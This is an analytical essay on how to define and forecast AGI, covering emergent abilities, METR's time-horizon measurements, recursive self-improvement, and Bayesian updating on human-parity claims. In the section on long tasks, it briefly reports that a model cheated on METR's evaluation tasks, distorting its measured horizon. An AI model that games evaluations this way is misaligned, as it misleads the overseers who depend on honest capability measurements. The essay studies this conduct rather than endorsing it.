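The thresholds researchers have proposed for premise 4 are all choices, like the number of correct answers a learner driver needs in a theory test. Some people expect an abrupt change in AI that doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line, either because new abilities will appear or because steady progress will start to have much larger effects.

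### Three kinds of threshold

People set some thresholds by convention. In many countries a person legally becomes an adult at 18 because courts and banks need a date, although nobody matures overnight. The 50th percentile of skilled adults, one proposed standard for AGI, is also a convention. If Google DeepMind raised it to the 60th, AGI would arrive later even though no system had changed.

A threshold can also be a jump in capability. Water changes little as it cools from 3°C to 1°C, but it freezes at 0°C, and this doesn't depend on the temperature scale people use. AI would have a similar threshold if models below a certain size couldn't plan at all and models above it planned as well as people.

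Finally, capability can rise gradually while its effects change suddenly. A river rising a centimetre an hour behind a flood wall may do no damage until it spills over the top and floods the town.

"The transition to AGI" could mean crossing any of these thresholds. Someone drafting a contract needs a convention, while someone who fears AI will start to improve itself worries about an abrupt effect. A system could cross one without crossing the others.

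"AGI" is also a vague word, like "tall". No exact height separates tall men from the rest, but a man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half is not. Similarly, Microsoft's 2016 transcription system was clearly not AGI, and a machine that could learn any job as well as the best people in it clearly would be. GPT-6 Astra falls somewhere between, so people who agree about its scores can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

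Even if no exact threshold separates AGI from earlier AI, the difference could still be real and the transition could be quick. Day and night differ, for example, though no exact moment separates them, and night falls quickly in the tropics.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The best-known claim of a jump in capability comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities. If that holds for general intelligence, researchers could have little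 warning of AGI.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. Many tests give a point only for a completely correct answer, so a model that gets most of a problem right scores the same as one that gets it all wrong. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p²⁰.

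| Accuracy on each step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The model's accuracy on each step rises by 19 points, while its success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to more than four in five. A short test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model with 80% accuracy per step would more often than not complete none of 50 such tasks and score zero. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the curve looks like a jump when researchers test only a few models along it.

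But users mostly care about the whole task. A company whose payroll software gets 19 steps out of 20 right may still pay everyone the wrong amount. For that company, the change from 1% to 82% is the difference between useless software and software worth checking and using. So even if the scoring objection is right, there is still a threshold, but it is an abrupt effect of smooth progress rather than a jump in capability. Someone who had measured the accuracy of each step could have predicted it.

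Later researchers questioned whether the smoother scores measured the right thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines two of these scores, including one based on the probability a model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. That probability can rise because the model has learned that answers are usually A, B, C or D, which raises the probability of the wrong options just as much.

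The other is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, with lower scores being better. On questions with four options, a model that ignores the question and always gives 100% to the same option averages 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth improvement like this could hide a later jump in ability.

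The paper instead compares models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the earlier paper's conclusion that some abilities appear when the loss falls below a threshold, even when the scores are continuous. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reviews evidence of abrupt improvement on particular tasks.

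Some abilities may really appear suddenly. A sudden transition to AGI would require many to appear at about the same time, which is a much stronger claim. Mertens and colleagues studied American job tasks and found mainly gradual improvement across many of them.

### How METR measures progress by degree

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

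1. Pay professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, use an expert's estimate instead.
2. Run the model six times on each task and score the results automatically.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the length of task at which the predicted chance is 50%, or 80%.

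The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, t has to be h divided by 4^(1/β), so a model whose success falls gradually has a large gap between the two horizons.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

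| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini's horizon at a 50% success rate but a shorter one at 80%, although the intervals overlap. Buyers might prefer Opus if they can check every result and Gemini if they can't. Extending the Opus curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

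Tasks of the same length must differ a great deal in difficulty, because the 50% horizons in the table are between four and ten times as long as the 80% horizons. If length alone made tasks hard, with the same risk of failure at every step, the ratio would be about three. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

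A time horizon has no natural point at which AGI begins, so a threshold of 40 hours, or 2,000, would be a pass mark that someone chose. METR also expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore pass the mark in programming and fall far short of it in other kinds of work.

### The trouble with long tasks

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Once a model solves some of the hardest ones, it becomes difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human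 completion times for long tasks are more often guesses.

Cheating also affected the results. In June METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks and some without a clear right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

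Even a reliable time horizon can mislead readers about the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could appear to improve sharply simply because its horizon had reached the 2-to-30-minute range.

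Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of them contrived and the sample of people small and biased. METR accepts some of this. Its tasks are self-contained, and it compares a model with a new employee or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. It has also found that models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

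OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's tasks, models released early in the year already had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours or more, meaning that they were expected to succeed at half the tasks that take a person that long. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI's figures aren't a clean test of that, because staff may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of somebody's job.

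### A loop that could sustain itself

Automated AI research is the most plausible case of smooth progress with abrupt effects. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors, which would then be better at designing the next ones. Developers call this recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can include human researchers, computers and many AI agents, so it doesn't require a program that rewrites itself.

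Whether the loop keeps itself going depends on how much of each improvement feeds into the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. An invented example with one loop shows the idea. Suppose that making AI 1% better raises research output by a%, and 1% more research output makes AI b% better. Multiplying a by b gives r, the further improvement that follows from the first 1%. That improvement leads to another, and the total is

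1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is below 1.

With r at 0.5, an initial improvement of 1% adds up to 2%. With r at 0.9, it adds up to 10%. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit because each round adds at least as much as the one before. In practice something would eventually slow the process, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. But r could creep from 0.9 to 1.1 with no jump in what any model can do, and the improvements would then grow with each round instead of shrinking.

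Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 and found that the real feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. In their model, AI can also improve at the benchmarks of AI research without improving at other valuable work.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR's researchers examine its internal data for 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing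 power wasn't the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

These figures are higher than Anthropic's own from a few weeks earlier. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also had data from unreleased models. Public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress at the old pace before and after it. With the unreleased models included, the change looked more like a lasting acceleration.

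Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several good reasons for caution that METR itself gave, including that the scores come from tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

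A doubling also doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. In the invented example, r = 0.5 doubles the pace of progress and leaves it there, so METR's result is compatible with the September calculation. The result is still concerning, because the same formula doubles the pace again if r rises from 0.5 to 0.75. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about that.

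OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024. The article also reports that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic use different indexes and periods, so the figures don't show that Anthropic is ahead, but they do show that a doubling at one company can't be assumed to hold across the field.

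A turning point might also appear in cost. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an AI agent achieves more than a human researcher for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, and the best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. Agents were already competitive for small improvements but not for expensive ones. If the horizon rose above the budget of a typical research project, a company could have a reason to hand over a great deal of work to agents at once.

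AI could substantially accelerate research before it can do all of it. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. Anyone who watches only for AI that needs no human help may therefore miss the acceleration.

### The case against treating AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for a line. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they ask why it wouldn't be obvious that someone had built AGI if it is so momentous. They argue that AGI marks no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. A company's declaration that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on. Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view that AI's impact will depend on its slow spread through society and not on a sudden breakthrough.

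This argument is convincing for most of the economy. A hospital that buys a model scoring above 90% still has to connect the model to its records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

The argument that AI is adopted slowly is less convincing for AI research, because the company that builds a model can start using it the same day. Its work already runs on software, and its staff know the system better than any customer. If a self-sustaining loop began there, capability could rise quickly before the rest of society had adapted to the previous model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the effects outside the company would still arrive slowly. That seems right for hospitals, but perhaps not for things like cyberattacks, which don't need the victim to adopt anything.

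### Why people still draw lines

Contracts, laws and forecasts need an event that either has or hasn't happened by a certain date. A court can't enforce a duty that begins when AI is "rather general", and two forecasters can't settle a bet about AGI unless they agree what would count. Like the legal adult age of 18, a conventional threshold for AGI is useful even if nothing special happens when a system crosses it.

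The threshold doesn't have to be AGI, however. According to the blogger natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their AGI clause with a fixed date in 2032, which requires no expert panel to verify.

Anthropic has set a line based on the pace of its research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reaches the line when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the line. After METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

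The rule is stated more precisely than progress can be measured. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times, just short of two. The uncertainty in both figures is far larger than that gap. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own assessment.

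A rule can allow for such uncertainty if the people writing it decide in advance whether they would rather require safeguards too early or too late. METR's interval for the overall pace is 1.5 to 2.8, so a rule that applied as soon as a doubling was plausible would already require the safeguards, while a rule that applied only once a doubling was almost certain would not.

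## How much a parity result should change a forecast of AGI

A parity result can make it more likely that AGI is near without proving it. How much more likely depends on how probable the result would be if AGI were near, compared with how probable it would be if AGI were still far off. If developers would probably have reached parity either way, the result is weak evidence, however impressive the system.

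### Two invented results

Take a forecaster who gives AGI, under some fixed definition, a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. "Near" will mean by that date. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(result if AGI is near) / P(result if AGI is not near).

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

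Suppose the first result is parity on one more reading test. The forecaster thinks developers had a 90% chance of reaching parity by now if AGI is near, and still a 75% chance if it isn't, because they can train for such tests. The ratio of the two chances is 1.2, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.30 and the forecast goes from 20% to 23%.

The second result is a system that learns a series of unfamiliar office jobs from short briefings as well as a good temp does. The forecaster gives this result a 50% chance if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds rise to 1.25 and the forecast rises to 56%.

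| | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if not | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test | 90% | 75% | 23% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar office jobs | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Much of the argument about premises 2 and 3 is about the number in the second column. Someone who suspects that a system can pass by a shortcut, or who agrees with Dreyfus that narrow success needs no common sense, will set that number close to the one in the first column, so the result will hardly change their forecast.

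The last column shows that failing a test should also change the forecast. Failing the reading test would cut it by more than half, because a system close to AGI ought to pass. For the same reason, the elementary questions that leading models still get wrong deserve attention.

How much a result should change a forecast also depends on how strongly the forecaster expected it. In the example, the forecaster thought parity on the reading test was 78% likely overall, so reaching it would not be much of a surprise. Someone who was certain that parity would come this year should not change their forecast at all when it does.

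### Chosen announcements and overlapping tests

Developers choose which results to announce. Suppose a company tries its model on ten independent tests, and each has a 30% chance of showing parity if AGI is near and a 10% chance if not. Parity on one test that the company named beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a 20% forecast to 43%. If the company names no test beforehand and announces only that it reached parity on at least one, the chance of that result is 97% if AGI is near and 65% if not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and the forecast rises only to 27%.

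A reader who knew about all ten attempts could do better by counting the failures as well. Few announcements make that possible.

When there are several parity results, the size of the update depends on whether they are independent. Five independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would take the forecaster from 20% to 66%, because the ratios multiply to about 7.6. If all five came from the same improvement, such as more training on exam questions, the last four would add nothing to the first, and the forecast should stop at 27%.

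Real benchmarks lie between these extremes, probably closer to the second. In Ilić and Gignac's study of language models, the average correlation between 12 tests was 0.73. A forecaster can't use that figure directly in Bayes' rule, which requires knowing how strongly the results depend on each other if AGI is near, and how strongly if it isn't. But the high correlation is a reason not to multiply the evidence from each result as if the results were independent.

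Many tests also share a bias toward tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam points out that benchmark designers need such tasks, which leaves out the messier parts of real work. If AI were improving mainly at tasks with clear answers, it could match human performance on dozens of benchmarks at around the same time while AGI remained distant. Success on messier work, such as a project that a demanding client accepts, is therefore more useful to a forecaster than the next few exam results.

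### What researchers expected in 2016

Some forecasts of parity on narrow tasks are now old enough to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, a few months before Microsoft's announcement about telephone calls. The 352 researchers who responded, 21% of those contacted, had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each estimated when some of 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that a well-funded laboratory could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to.

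The speech milestone was to transcribe varied accents in a noisy place "as well as a typical human can". The translation milestone was to do about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most types of text and most popular languages. The median forecasts were 7.8 and 8 years, which put both milestones in 2024.

Levermore (2023) scored the survey as of February 2023 and judged that AI had reached the speech milestone but not the translation one. The respondents had given each milestone between a 10% and a 50% chance of being reached by then, so neither result is strong evidence against their forecasts.

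Whether the translation forecast has come true depends heavily on the wording. The survey asked about matching an unskilled amateur, but the paper's abstract refers only to "translating languages", and the caption of its main chart describes the milestones as matching experts or professionals. In 2018, Microsoft's system was already close to professional translators in accuracy, at least on isolated sentences of Chinese news, so it may have matched an amateur there. But that result covered only one language pair and one kind of text, far short of the "most" in the survey question. By 2024, the amateur version had probably come true for widely used languages. The professional version is harder to judge, because raters of texts from that year's contest still preferred the human translation for fluency.

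The speech milestone has a similar limitation. Whisper later matched or beat native listeners in noise, but researchers have rarely tested people and machines on the same recordings of varied accents, and even more rarely with noise added. Levermore's verdict is reasonable if the human standard is a typical listener, but it would be less secure if the standard in the question had been IBM's careful transcribers.

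The form of the question changed the answers. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. Grace and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer. Levermore used only the first kind, for which the medians were 10 years for speech and 7 for translation. AI reached the speech milestone more than three years earlier than the 10-year median, but about a year earlier than the combined figure.

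Announcements of parity don't seem to have made researchers expect human-level translation sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a repeat survey from 2019, the year after Microsoft claimed parity. Nine researchers estimated when human-level translation would have a 50% chance of being achieved. Their median answer was 10 years, or 2029, with answers ranging from 1 year to 200. The sample is tiny, but these answers suggest that some specialists had discounted Microsoft's claim.

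Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and the respondents' answers had implied about nine. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. He called this fairly good, but it is only slightly better than the 0.22 for giving every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32). The researchers were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but their knowledge of which were easier added little by this measure. Levermore rounded many of their probabilities down, which may have hurt their score.

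As he warned, his scoring is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the respondents' longer forecasts. They expected AI to take 43 years to routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. By late 2026 that forecast looked far too long, even if people still choose many of the problems.

The survey's forecasts of general AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they collectively gave an even chance of this within 45 years. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast was 122 years. Grace and colleagues call the two questions logically similar. The 77-year gap is much larger than any change in a forecast that a single parity result could justify.

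### How quickly hard tests fell

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI benchmark scores would rise. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of coloured-grid puzzles, the best score was 3.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for Astra in September 2026.

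The FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all the problems in June 2026. Faulty problems can't explain much of the rise, though, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the sound problems.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and others' forecasts with what happened. He was more optimistic than most of the panel he had joined in August 2025, but the mathematics and coding results still exceeded his forecasts.

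| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently in September 2026 |

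Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed somewhere between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. He argues that on many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A system that fails nearly everything can therefore be much closer to passing than it looks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, including one in mathematics and one in general knowledge.

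The implications for AGI are less obvious. AI may be improving faster than forecasters thought, in which case they should expect AGI sooner too. Or the tests may have been easier to pass without general intelligence than forecasters had assumed. In Bayesian terms, the results were much more likely if AGI is near under the first explanation, while the second raises the probability of seeing them even if it isn't.

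AI's progress in mathematics favours the first reading for that field. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, and having new ideas, but AI moved quickly from one to the other. The Remote Labor Index favours the second reading, since the best system was still failing more than four-fifths of its freelance projects in July 2026. A forecaster can accept both readings by expecting AI mathematicians much sooner and AI that can do any desk job somewhat sooner.

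### AGI forecasts over the same months

While those scores were rising, one of the most-quoted AGI forecasts moved later. It comes from Metaculus, a website that publishes combined predictions from members of the public. In August 2025 the median answer to its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. In June 2026 the median was 23 June 2028, and by late July it was two months later still. The expected wait had grown from about 20 months to 25.

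The explanation is probably that the question combines several narrow tests. A single system must pass a demanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. The question also limits how many SAT papers the system may have seen in training, which is a difficult condition for models trained on much of the internet. If four such conditions each had an independent 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance of all four being met by then would be only 41%.

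The date therefore depends on when the last condition is met and on whether anyone runs the tests. Results in research mathematics barely affect the date, because few people doubted that a model could pass the SAT.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May. To count as AGI, a commercial system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

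Readers often quote 2050 without its condition. As a rough guide only, multiplying the two medians gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

A system could beat professionals in 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and still fail this definition because of the last one. That makes the panel's late date easier to understand, but the panel has also underestimated progress on shorter-term questions. While the survey was still open, a new model almost reached the median expert's end-of-year forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's 80% time horizon.

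The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts different events, and its forecasts have moved much further. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system that an AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than he had thought. By August the group had become less happy with that evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they didn't know which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

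The largest change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

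Their reasoning is a real example of the Bayesian calculation. They read METR's report as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November below 4%. A surprising result is evidence for fast progress only if it is less likely on the slower view, as this one was. But METR's estimate could be wrong, and when every model gives a finding such a low probability, measurement error becomes a serious rival explanation. An error could have produced the same report whether AGI was near or not, so allowing for one brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

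In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that people who changed their minds dramatically should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies had already said.

According to Inc. Russia, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg also raised his forecast in November, from a 50% to a 65% probability of AGI by 2028, amid a run of scientific results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If those results were the only reason, they had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for him, which would take someone who started at 20% to 32%. That change is substantial, but modest given that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most famous problem in mathematics.

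An even bolder forecast, "AGI 2027", ends the latest list of predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report. Jason Lee (2026) discusses the report in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"). Benaich scores his predictions every year and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous ten. But "AGI 2027" comes with no definition, so it is unclear how he could score it.

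| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of narrow tests | June 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every desk occupation at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces all human researchers at an AI company | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
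| Legg, November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |

Definitions explain some of these differences but not all. The AI Futures Project gives about an even chance that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028. That is close to the panel's definition of AGI, but the panel's median date is more than two decades later. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report. The two groups also disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up, and such a speed-up would affect the date far more than another benchmark result. People who join a project about imminent AGI are also likely to have expected it sooner before they joined.

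### Radiology after parity

If parity on a test meant that machines could do the work, employers should eventually need fewer people. Radiology is a well-known case because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since software would outperform them within five years. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

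AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's forecast as missed. American hospitals kept hiring. In 2025 they offered a record 1,208 radiology training places, as Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*, and the share of posts they couldn't fill was also the highest on record.

CheXNet's test covered one disease on one kind of image. Radiologists read many kinds of scan for many conditions, some too rare for a program to have learned well. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Software that interpreted every image perfectly would still leave them nearly two-thirds of their work, and if it made scans cheaper, doctors might order more.

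A result on one task, such as CheXNet's, implies little about a whole job, even if it is correct. The radiology case is also weaker evidence about general models, because a system that could read the scan, discuss it with the surgeon and write the report would cover much more of the work. Laws and insurers may still require a doctor's signature, so job losses could lag well behind what the system can do. A forecaster who waits for mass redundancies would therefore recognise AGI late.

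Todd also finds no large effect on employment or economic output so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. But four of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger failed, including claims that AI would soon be smarter than any human and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so these five can't represent forecasting in general. Still, they seem at odds with Todd's finding that nearly everyone expected progress to be slower than it was. The most likely explanation is that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would pass tests, while the boldest of them overestimated how soon passing them would change who does the work.

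### A new parity claim, in forecasting itself

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested AI had reached parity with superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

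This result deserves more weight than another exam result. The answers didn't exist when the systems made their predictions, so no developer could have trained on them, and the questions covered many subjects. The result also came early. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster had predicted in February that AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028.

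Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that the leading entrants are usually specialised systems with software built for forecasting, and that general chatbots are about six months behind. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) when the institute tested it about a year earlier, and specialists still think superforecasters are ahead on those. A government choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts, so parity on ordinary questions doesn't yet mean it can dismiss its human advisers.

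### Questions for any parity claim

1. Did the developer name the test and the pass mark beforehand? If not, the result may be the best of many attempts.
2. Which people did the system match, and under what conditions? A tie with hurried crowd workers is much likelier than a tie with careful specialists, whether or not AGI is near.
3. Would a larger study show equivalence? A small study can easily miss a real gap.
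4. Could a system pass without the ability in the test's name? Every shortcut raises the chance of the same result in a world where AGI is far off.
5. Did the forecaster already expect it? A forecast that assumed the result has already taken it into account.
6. How much does it add to earlier results? A second test that depends on the same training or skill is partly a repeat of the first.
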